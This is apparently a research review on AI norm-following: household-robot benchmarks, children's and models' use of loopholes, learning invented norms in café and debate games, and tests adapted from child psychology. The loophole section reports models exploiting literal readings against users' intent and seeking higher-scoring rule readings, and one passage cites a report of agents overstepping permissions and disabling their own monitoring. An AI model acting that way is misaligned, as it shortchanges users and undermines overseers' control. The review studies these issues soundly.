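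The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of runs and followed the norm in 24.7 per cent. In 779 of the 1,650 runs, or nearly half, they reached the goal but broke the norm. They did worst on tasks that required tidying up. They reached their goals in more than 60 per cent of the runs involving shared objects or used dishes, but they never put the objects back or washed the dishes properly.

The models could often do better with a reminder. They followed the norm in 43.9 per cent of runs when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and in 63.8 per cent when the researchers stated the rule itself. The increase was especially large for staying out of private rooms, from 0.7 to 71.3 per cent. Much of the problem was therefore that the models did not consider the norm when planning unless they were reminded.

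The researchers also tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it succeeded.

| What the model received besides the request | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| The broad category of norm | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| A hint written by a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
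| A description of the relevant objects | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

A list of five general norms hardly helped, although nobody had checked whether they suited the scene. Describing the relevant objects without mentioning any norm helped almost as much as giving the rule. *NormAct* concludes that the model's main difficulty is noticing which parts of a scene matter, rather than lacking knowledge of norms.

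That conclusion is plausible, but a description written by a person is also a hint. If someone asks for a glass of water and adds that the tap is running, the listener will assume they mentioned the tap for a reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model inferring why the writer chose those details. The small trained model avoids part of this problem because it works from the picture and the goal, without a person picking out the details in each new scene. Its hints more than doubled Gemini's compliance. But its developers had trained it to look for norms and suggest one, so its hints do more than describe the scene.

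Models that were told the rule still sometimes failed to both follow it and achieve their goal. With no help, the models failed to identify the relevant norm in 47.3 per cent of runs, and this fell to 12.5 per cent when the researchers stated the rule. But the share of runs in which a model sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. For example, a robot that knows it must not interrupt a conversation still has to find another way to deliver its message.

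These results challenge the idea that norm-following is pattern completion. On that theory, models should follow well-known norms automatically, because their weights already contain them. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the models were completing a different pattern. A prompt that asks for a list of actions to reach a goal may lead the model to imitate a planning program rather than a considerate visitor. If so, telling the model that it is a guest in someone's home might help as much as naming a category of norm. This would be easy to test, and the result could count against the theory.

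The *NormAct* scores are not directly comparable with those of Strimling and colleagues, because the models, norms and format all differed. The scenes in *NormAct* are also simple simulations, and some of its norms vary between households. For example, some hosts prefer that guests leave the dishes alone. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence, because the same model faced the same scene and goal, and only the help it received changed.

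### Doing what was said but not what was meant

An agent that walks past a queue may not have recognised it as one. Children who use loopholes are a clearer case of understanding what someone wants and deciding not to do it. Psychologists use "loophole" to mean a reading of a request that the words allow but the speaker did not intend. For example, a mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back, and her daughter piles all the toys on the bed.

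Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said 60 per cent of the children used loopholes or had in the past. On average, they said this began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight and tapered off at nine or ten. The last figure is probably too low, because it leaves out children who were still using loopholes.

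Parents gave examples involving many kinds of request. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch. A later set of examples, in Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, includes a child who had to hold hands while crossing the road and held their own hand.

Any of these could be an honest mistake, and parents may give their children too much credit for cunning. The best evidence that children understand both the literal and the intended meaning comes from asking them about other children. In a small pilot study by Bridgers and colleagues, one child explained that the girl in a story was doing "what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant". Children in the pilot also expected a loophole to cause less trouble than open disobedience, which gives a child who wants to avoid a task a reason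 to use one instead of refusing.

*Learning Loopholes* reported four follow-up studies with 733 participants. Children aged five to ten predicted that others would be more likely to use a loophole when their own goals conflicted with the request. This suggests that children don't think of loopholes as misunderstandings, because a conflict of goals shouldn't make a sentence harder to understand. Children also got better at inventing loopholes with age, and according to Scientific American could do it reliably by eight.

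Understanding an intention and honouring it are therefore separate. The daughter who piles up her toys has inferred what her mother wants, and her response depends on that inference. Both obedience and disobedience are imperfect signs of what a child understands.

### Language models and loopholes

Researchers often describe AI systems as exploiting loopholes when they find an unintended way to achieve a high score. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) argues that this description is usually wrong, because only the designer knows that the goal can be read in two ways. The program maximises its score without first working out what the designer meant and then choosing another reading.

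To test whether language models could recognise real loopholes, researchers gave models and children the same stories about parents' requests. Several of the larger models judged, as children did, that a loophole would lead to more trouble than obeying and less than refusing. The models found it harder to invent loopholes. Children aged eight and nine produced more loopholes than any other kind of answer, and no model came close to matching them. Many of the models' answers involved hiding or pretending, and the answers were often so confused that the two researchers who classified them initially agreed on only 63 per cent. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the most capable models it tested were versions of GPT-3.

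Two years later, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models would act on a loophole themselves. They told a model to keep as many of its objects as it could while complying with the user. The user then asked for something like "some gold rings". People who ask for some rings nearly always want more than one, but a single ring arguably satisfies the literal request.

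In a separate multiple-choice question, all the larger models correctly chose the answer that the user wanted more than one object, but this did not determine how many they gave. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give only one. Other models that also answered correctly, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally gave more.

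A second experiment used rules that could be read in two ways. In a card game, a card might earn 10 points if it was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. A heart-shaped card with an H earns 10 points on one reading and 90 on the other. Choi and colleagues also swapped the points around, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain no advantage overall. Several of the stronger models did gain an advantage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most among the commercial models. In one case it worked out the first reading, noted that its instructions were to get as many points as possible, and switched to the second. It was still far from always choosing the higher-scoring reading.

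A similar experiment with tax rules gave less clear results. Most of the strongest models answered that the government would prefer people to pay less tax, sometimes reasoning that high rates harm the economy. A model that picks the lower rate on this assumption is not knowingly going against anyone's wishes.

The models also used loopholes less selectively than people do. Llama and Gemini gave away one object whether they had ten or ten thousand, and the object's price made little difference, though a person would probably be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars. People's use of loopholes also depends on who is asking, but in 36 stories written for research on people, models showed no consistent difference between requests from a boss, an equal and a subordinate. Children look for loopholes when refusing would have bad consequences, and nothing in these results suggests that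 such consequences influenced the models' responses. These models are all old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

The comparison with children has another weakness. The girl with the toys wants to keep playing, but the models had no reason to keep the rings until the researchers told them to keep as many as possible. A model that hands over one ring disappoints the user but follows its other instructions, like a shop assistant whose manager has said to limit free samples. The experiment shows how models settle a conflict between two people's wishes, not that they have wishes of their own. The result is the same for the user, who usually cannot see the other instructions.

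The distinction between knowing a norm and acting on it matters more when agents can act without supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as giving them more permission than people had intended, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Such an agent may have misunderstood what the instruction covered, or it may have understood and gone further anyway to finish its task. Clearer instructions should help with the first problem but may do little for the second.

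One way to tell whether a system doesn't know a norm or knows it but doesn't act on it is to repeat the same request with and without a competing goal. Suppose a robot brings a full plate when a resident asks for some biscuits, but brings a single biscuit on a day when the manager has told it to make the packet last. The first day shows that the robot can interpret "some biscuits" in the ordinary way, so teaching it what the phrase means would not correct its behaviour on the second day.

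## Learning an unfamiliar norm from behaviour and sanctions

A robot can learn from text what people usually mean by "some biscuits", but not which armchair the residents of a particular home leave empty. In autumn 2026, two research teams published tests of whether current models can discover such norms by observing a group's behaviour and sanctions. Both teams invented their norms so that no model could succeed by remembering its training text.

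### Arbitrary norms in AI research

AI researchers studied arbitrary norms before they used them to test language models. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and "silly" if it doesn't. Their main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow, although smoking the feathers seems to do nothing. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with shotguns.

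A machine that learned only the steps that make an arrow fly would leave the feathers unsmoked, which would break a norm. The Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and shafts that are much too long, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. This suggests that their arrow-making customs are norms, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one man, who may have drifted away from the group before he changed his arrows.

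Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that arbitrary norms let members check whether the group still enforces its rules at all. Thefts are rare, but people can see every day whether anyone minds a breach of the dress code. The researchers tested this idea by simulating groups of 100 agents, who benefited from staying only if more than half of the group would punish a breach. In one test, 60 per cent would punish, but the agents were unsure of this and could leave. When nine in ten interactions concerned arbitrary rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent would punish, the groups with many arbitrary rules broke up sooner, which was better for the agents.

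This works only if enforcement places little burden on the agents. The simulation also favours arbitrary rules by assuming that they add interactions without displacing any that matter. When the agents already knew roughly how many members would punish, arbitrary rules left them worse off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that treated all enforced rules alike could make two mistakes. It might expect speed limits to vary from place to place as freely as dress codes do. It might also treat every rule as equally important when it can't follow them all. For example, a care robot should break a rule against crossing in front of the television if it has to in order to reach a resident who has fallen.

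In 2022, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Groups of eight agents foraged for berries on a grid and learned by trial and error. One colour of berry was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating one, an agent got only one point per berry instead of four. Without any rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. In other groups it was taboo, and an agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent that zapped the offender with a beam gained 15 points, and the offender lost 35. These groups learned to avoid the berry.

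In a third set of groups, a harmless berry was taboo as well. These agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster, and in the middle of training their groups earned more in total, despite punishing agents for eating a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues explain that chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at it, whereas they have to learn to avoid each colour of taboo berry separately. Among the groups with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker among groups with two taboos (−0.39) and could be chance with 15 groups.

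These agents did not face the newcomer's problem, because the change of colour identified every offender and the agents learned what to avoid by being punished themselves over roughly a billion time steps.

An outsider may also find it hard to tell whether a rule is arbitrary. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes cooks in some Latin American groups who add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize. The cooks generally can't explain this except as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a potentially fatal disease. A newcomer therefore has a reason besides avoiding sanctions to follow rules whose purpose it cannot see.

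### A café with a hidden norm

Li and colleagues turned the newcomer's problem into a grid game set in a café with chairs, a counter and three doors. There are six to ten agents, in orange, green or blue shirts. The model controls one of them, the newcomer, which has an errand such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Scripts control the others. During the learning phase, all but one of the scripted agents follow a hidden norm. The exception ignores it, so that the newcomer can observe breaches and sanctions. The newcomer earns 10 points for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 for each step and loses 20 for a breach, which cancels the points from both goals.

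The model spends 200 steps in the café and writes down its best guess at the norm after each one. The researchers then keep its last guess unchanged and test it in new situations, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the model reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

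There are 50 norms in four families. The table shows the percentage of joint successes in the café.

| Family | Example of a norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody leaves by the bottom door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure (11) | Agents move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 84.8 | 100 |
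| Coordination (16) | The queue goes one step left, then straight back | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88 |
| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67 |
| All | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88 |

Most of the failures came from models not finding the norm, rather than from difficulty with the errands or with obeying the norm. Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7 per cent of runs once it knew the norm. The norms that models learned carried over fairly well to other places, where Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent. Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café. The failures in the household scenes of *NormAct* were different, because models there often overlooked norms that they already knew.

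The human figure needs care because it is the best result for each norm, not an average. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. Suppose each person had a 41 per cent chance of mastering any given norm. The chance that at least one of four people would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^4 \approx 0.88.$$

This is only an illustration, because real norms differ in difficulty, but the 88 per cent is compatible with an average person doing worse than Opus 5. Li and colleagues included the human test mainly to check that people could solve the game, and it shows that they could.

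They also trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps of practice for each norm. The two versions had joint success rates of 8.0 and 12.7 per cent. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, the networks had reached nearly all their goals in the café. With the penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the test runs they only waited. The benchmark counts errands as well as breaches because a newcomer who only waits will break few norms.

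The language models had one advantage over a real newcomer. They were told that a social norm might apply, that a red cross marked a breach, and that their job was to work out the norm. People on their first day in a care home often don't realise there is a norm to work out.

### 173 moves that nobody punished

To track what the models were learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written guess against the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70 per cent of a sample of its scores. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of perfect, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

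The guesses improved most after a model broke the norm itself. They improved less after the model saw another agent receive a sanction, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without any sanction, but it kept this guess until it received a sanction itself.

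In this game every breach draws a sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the theory. The evidence would have been overwhelming even in a very lax group. If members overlooked nine breaches in ten, the probability of all 173 going unpunished would be

$$0.9^{173} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 80 million. The model ignored the kind of evidence that halved the possible rules about the armchair by the window, where a second care worker sat down and nobody minded.

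But the way the game presents sanctions may explain part of this. When the model itself breaks the norm, both its written instructions and its record of past steps include this. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red cross in one picture. The record lists where the other agents stood at each of the last ten steps, but not whether any of them had a cross, so a model that misread a picture could not use the record to correct its mistake. Adding every agent's sanctions to the text would be a simple way to find out how much of the gap comes from the format.

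Most people who played the game said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) reports that people also adjust how they punish breaches after watching others do so. The models in the café could not show this because they could only move or wait.

The models also believed in many norms that did not exist. Opus 5 often ended with a list of four or more rules, of which 43 per cent had no basis and 29 per cent only repeated its instructions. For one of the queueing norms, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. Three-year-olds and the simulated apple-gatherers also infer norms that do not exist. In this game, a ten-step detour loses one point and a breach loses 20, so taking such a detour to follow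 a doubtful rule improves the expected score whenever the chance that the rule is real exceeds one in 20. Opus 5 had the best score despite its false rules, and perhaps partly because of them. False rules would be a bigger problem for a care robot if they kept it out of half the common room.

### Training a model to find norms

To test whether models can learn to use the evidence they are given, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. They compared four kinds of exercise.

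| What the model practised | Accuracy at the exercise, before and after | Joint success in the café, new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging whether another agent's move is a breach | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Choosing actions and judging moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

Training made the model much better at every exercise, including with norms it had not practised on, but barely helped it in the full game. The 13.7 per cent success rate is seven successful runs out of 51, from three tests on each of 17 norms. After training, the model still hardly changed its guesses when it saw what happened to other agents. Yet it had learned to judge other agents' moves from a record of behaviour and sanctions when asked, so it apparently had some of the skill but didn't use it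 unprompted. A larger model might benefit more, since this one started with no joint successes.

### Earning a place in a debate

In an experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer (the small model Gemma 3 4B) answers difficult exam questions in a conversation with two established group members (both GPT-5 Nano). The members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message follows the group's norm, and seeing that reasoning makes its own answers more accurate. The 48 norms concern how a message is written, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, using exactly three paragraphs, or starting with the invented word "gramblix". Over 50 questions, the newcomer shifts from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

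In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet. They then added what they call normative modules, which rewrite the newcomer's message before it goes out. A separate language model runs the module, in one of four ways:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the members' past messages, without stating a rule.
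- Infer + Edit writes down a rule in a sentence or two and then applies it.
- Theory of Mind guesses what each member believes the norm to be, and combines the guesses.
- Contrastive compares messages from members with messages that the group refused to answer.

All of these helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, with about 61 per cent of messages following the norm. Results also depended on the model. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B reached 69 per cent, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano reached about 35 per cent. More elaborate reasoning about minds barely helped. In a test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, Theory of Mind rose from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent when the reasoning also covered what the members thought of the newcomer.

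Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that an agent needs a component built for norms. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the instructions differed. The memory-only newcomer's instructions didn't mention a norm and told it only to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others would not engage. Three of the four modules were instructed to look for a norm or a "criteria", so some of their advantage may come from being told that there was a norm to find. A fairer baseline would add one sentence telling the memory-only newcomer the same thing.

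The scores also depend on both working out a norm and being able to follow it. Newcomers usually managed to insert a symbol or phrase (61 per cent), but seldom used a word an exact number of times (17 per cent), which is hard for language models even when they are told the rule. Other differences are harder to explain. With Direct Edit and Qwen3 8B, the newcomer began its messages with the required word 62 per cent of the time when the word was "gramblix", but less than 2 per cent of the time when it was "zorbax". A newcomer that had understood one of these norms should have been able to follow the other.

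### Copying habits along with the norm

Members of real groups also have personal habits, which a newcomer should be able to ignore. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that no one enforced. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members also used stars, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. In another debate, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module instead inferred that "velmish" was compulsory.

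This is overimitation in a broad sense, since the newcomer copies things its purpose doesn't require. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Modules that took sanctions into account did somewhat better. But the instructions for Theory of Mind were already to look for what every member's message contained, so the lightning bolt should have stood out from habits that only some members had.

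The researchers then capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for the answer or the norm. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, each by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models.

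Wynn and colleagues infer that the models went on copying regardless, and contrast them with children, who copy less when copying puts someone at a disadvantage. The inference is plausible but indirect. The sonnets also made the members' messages longer, so the real norm may have been harder to spot, and a newcomer that missed it would score badly even if it copied nothing. Neither this study nor Li and colleagues' tested children. The finding about children is also clearest when the disadvantage falls on someone else, and the children who raced the orangutan puppet kept copying, as these models seem to have done.

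### Do the two studies disagree?

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more favourable result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave the other agents an extra behaviour that carried no sanction. In some runs all of them used the same exit, and in others they paused after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the two that forbade a door. Li and colleagues report that it never mistook the extra behaviour for the norm. In one of the door cases, however, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way, so the extra behaviour did affect what it inferred.

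| | Café | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model that works out the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B |
| What it controls | Moves on a grid | The wording of a message |
| Who shows the irrelevant behaviour | All the other agents | Individual members |
| Sign of copying | The model's stated norm and its success rate | The habit turns up in its messages |

The most obvious explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the debate. If so, the problem may shrink as models improve, and companies have released stronger ones since both studies. But the café test was also easy, because Li and colleagues chose norms that the model had already mastered. The result is therefore little evidence about norms the model finds hard, where a distraction is more likely to influence its answers. And because they chose norms with perfect scores, a few of those scores would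 probably have dropped on a second try even without a distraction.

Success in the café is also a poor measure of copying. An agent that copied the pauses would lose a little time but could still reach both goals without a breach, so its run would count as perfect. In the debate, any copied habit is visible in the message. The debate modules also encourage copying, because they work by making the newcomer's message more like the members' messages. An agent in the café, by contrast, has no reason to pause unless it thinks it must.

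### What a selective learner has to work out

To separate a norm from a habit, a learner has to ask whether the same act without a given feature would have drawn a sanction. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should be built around this question. For a feature *x* that might be compulsory, the learner needs to estimate

$$P(\text{sanction} \mid \text{act without } x) - P(\text{sanction} \mid \text{same act with } x).$$

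If the group always enforces its norms, the difference is 1 when *x* is compulsory, 0 when it is only a habit, and −1 when it is forbidden. Habits also appear often in accepted messages, so the frequency of *x* in them is not enough to show that it is compulsory.

Suppose a newcomer to the debate has the following evidence.

| Sender | Lightning bolt | Star | "velmish" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
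| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | Others share their reasoning |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | Others share their reasoning |
| Newcomer | No | No | No | "No response." |
| Newcomer, after copying everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Others share their reasoning |

If the norm makes one or more of these features compulsory, there are seven possible norms. The newcomer's own two messages fit all seven. Member A's message shows that "velmish" is optional, which leaves three. Member B's message shows that the star is optional too, which leaves only the norm that requires the lightning bolt. The two messages that identify the norm therefore came from other people, and neither was punished. This kind of evidence had the least effect on the models in the café.

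A newcomer who learns mainly from its own results can easily get stuck here. It copies everything, the others start talking to it, and it has no reason to stop using "velmish". The same way of learning works better in the café. An agent that walks without pausing, its default, soon finds that nothing happens to it, even if everyone else pauses. Both results could therefore come from the same weakness. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by giving an irrelevant habit to one agent in the café, or to every member of the debate.

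When every member shares a habit, a newcomer can't tell from watching whether it is compulsory, and has to leave it out to find out. It can test several habits at once. If exactly one of eight copied features is compulsory, the newcomer can leave four out of a message. If it gets an answer, the compulsory feature is among the four it kept, and if it is refused, the feature is among the four it dropped. Halving the remaining features in this way identifies the norm in three messages. In the debate, the newcomer loses one round of help for each wrong guess. In a care home, residents would bear the consequences of some of the experiments, so a robot there has more reason to learn what it can from what residents already let each other do.

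## Whether tests made for children measure norm understanding in AI

The café and the debate used norms that researchers had invented for machines. Many other researchers test models with tasks that psychologists designed for children. These tasks are attractive because psychologists have refined them over decades and know roughly when children begin to pass them. The argument is that if a task shows that young children can read intentions or recognise a norm, a model that passes it must have the same ability. This holds only if a pass means the same thing for a model as for a child, and if the model has really done the same task.

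Whether tests made for children measure norm understanding in AI is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to check it. The tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability and be somewhat relevant to real settings. Scores should also rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, but not with scores on tests of something else. If scores on a test of norm understanding mostly followed reading skill, for example, the test would probably be measuring reading.

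AI researchers often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. A task borrowed from psychology comes with evidence about what it measures in children, but much of that evidence may not apply to a model.

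### Why a pass is weaker evidence for a model

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use the mirror test to illustrate the problem. A child with a red dot on their forehead looks in a mirror and touches their own forehead, which suggests that they recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself. That wouldn't make the test a bad one for children, because nobody has programmed them to touch their foreheads.

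A pass is therefore informative only if someone without the ability would probably fail. Its strength as evidence is

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no ability})}.$$

Suppose a child passes a task with probability 0.9 if they have the ability it tests and 0.1 if they don't. A pass is 9 times as likely with the ability as without it, so it raises the probability that the child has the ability from 0.5 to 0.9. A model that has read a lot about the task might pass with probability 0.95 if it has the ability and 0.8 if it doesn't. The ratio is then about 1.2, and a pass raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.54. These invented numbers show how a model can score higher than a child and still give us less reason to credit it with the ability. In this example, a failure by the model would be more informative than a pass, since it would lower the probability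 from 0.5 to 0.2.

In an early study, *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) turned 12 classic experiments into text for LaMDA, a Google language model. In pilot tests, LaMDA cited published papers in its answers. One experiment used the word "blicket", which psychologists had invented so that children could not have heard it before. By then the word was common in the research literature, so Kosoy and colleagues changed it to "zerpda", which LaMDA confidently identified as a bright blue wig. They also renamed the characters and objects in other tasks.

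On a scale from 0 to 5, LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral tasks, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on understanding other minds and 1.34 on cause and effect. Kosoy and colleagues suggested that the core of social and moral understanding might be learnable from language. LaMDA is long out of date, but its only perfect score is still instructive. It was for preferring a helpful character to one who gets in the way, a preference that infants did not show in the later ManyBabies study. LaMDA may have passed because people generally write that helping is good. It scored only 1.98 on a task based on Woodward's work on goals, where the evidence about infants is much stronger.

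Any doubts about a children's task also apply when it is used to test a machine. Psychologists still disagree about whether three-year-olds who correct a puppet understand that it broke a norm, and the same disagreement would apply to a model that made the same corrections.

### Meltzoff's experiment as a multiple-choice question

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection of such tasks. Its 8,513 questions, from 46 kinds of task, test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Experts adapted each task and wrote examples, and GPT-5.1 then expanded most of them into many more scenes. Graduate students in philosophy and AI checked the results. The researchers tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025, including GPT-5.1. Each model answered every question five times, with the options reordered each time, and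 had to give only a letter, without any reasoning.

One of the tasks, with 105 questions, is based on Meltzoff's experiment in which toddlers completed actions that an adult had failed to complete. In the published example, you are with a man called Kazuha, who swings a sword at some bamboo but narrowly misses and scratches a passing cat. Kazuha believes he has not achieved his goal, and the question asks what you could do to achieve his goal. The right answer is to cut the bamboo with an axe, and the other options are to crack a whip, kill the cat with a kitchen knife or perform a sword dance.

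This is a reasonable question about intentions, but it differs from Meltzoff's task in three important ways. Meltzoff's adult gave no sign of failure in his face or words, so the toddlers had to recognise the failure from his movements. Here, the text states that the sword missed the bamboo and that Kazuha had not achieved his goal. The toddlers also had to think of the intended action and carry it out, while the model only has to pick it from four options. Finally, Meltzoff's control groups showed how often toddlers would produce the action without seeing the failed attempt. Every scene in this task contains a failed attempt, so there is no such baseline, and a model might choose the axe just because swords and bamboo suggest cutting.

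The best models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1, answered more than 80 per cent of all the questions correctly, compared with 45 to 55 per cent for the old Llama 2 models. Tong and colleagues show accuracy on the intention tasks only in charts. For the re-enactment questions, their tables show that GPT-5.1's answers matched those of both human checkers 95.8 per cent of the time, and that the two checkers agreed with each other equally often. GPT-5.1 had written these questions along with the answers, so its figure mostly shows that the questions were clear, rather than how well the model can answer them.

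Turning a task into text can also make it harder. One CogToM task tests whether someone understands that another person sees a different side of an object, which young children can do. The example uses a die with pictures in place of the numbers 1 to 6, whose opposite faces add up to seven. The model is told that it sees the sun and asked what the person opposite sees. It has to convert the sun to 1, subtract 1 from seven, and convert 6 back to a snowflake, without writing anything down. Median accuracy across the two perception tasks was only about 20 per cent. Some of those failures may be errors in arithmetic or spatial reasoning rather than a failure to understand that people see different things.

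Hu and colleagues raise the subtler problem that everything in a written description seems relevant, because people usually mention things for a reason. In their example, Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents, a reader may take this as a hint that she will have to rely on the label. Someone watching Sam in real life would not think about whether she could smell or taste them. The object descriptions that helped models in *NormAct* may have worked as hints in the same way.

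A text version of the daxing experiments would lose even more. Their main evidence is that children object without being asked. A model normally responds to a prompt, so the researcher would have to ask whether Max had done it correctly, which already suggests that there is a correct way. Even in children, this question and spontaneous protest can give different results, as they did for three-year-olds in the marble game. A text question is therefore closer to a test of norm knowledge than of normative competence.

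### When a small change breaks the answer

Researchers can find out whether a model is repeating a familiar answer by changing a detail that should change the answer. In 2023, Tomer Ullman did this with the popcorn story. In the usual version, Sam can't see into the bag, so she believes the label and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

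At the time, this was strong evidence that the model had learned the usual answer without the reasoning behind it. But Hu and colleagues point out that such changes also make a story more complicated. A later experiment found that people did worse on the altered stories too, though not as badly as the models. A model might answer wrongly because it doesn't know what "transparent" implies, which has little to do with understanding minds.

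Current models handle most of these changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven changes like Ullman's, so that models could not have read them before. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, and ran Claude both with and without reasoning before it answered. On five of the changes, Claude earned all the points with reasoning and 70 per cent without it, while the other three models earned 85 to 90 per cent.

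The remaining two changes were much harder. GPT-5 got half marks on one of them, and every other score was zero. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and also leaves. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as wrong. They think the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene, presumably because the flower now lies on top of the suitcase, where Adu will see it on coming in. The right answer is less clear than it looks, since a person might well walk over to the chest out of habit before noticing the flower. It would help to know how people answer this item.

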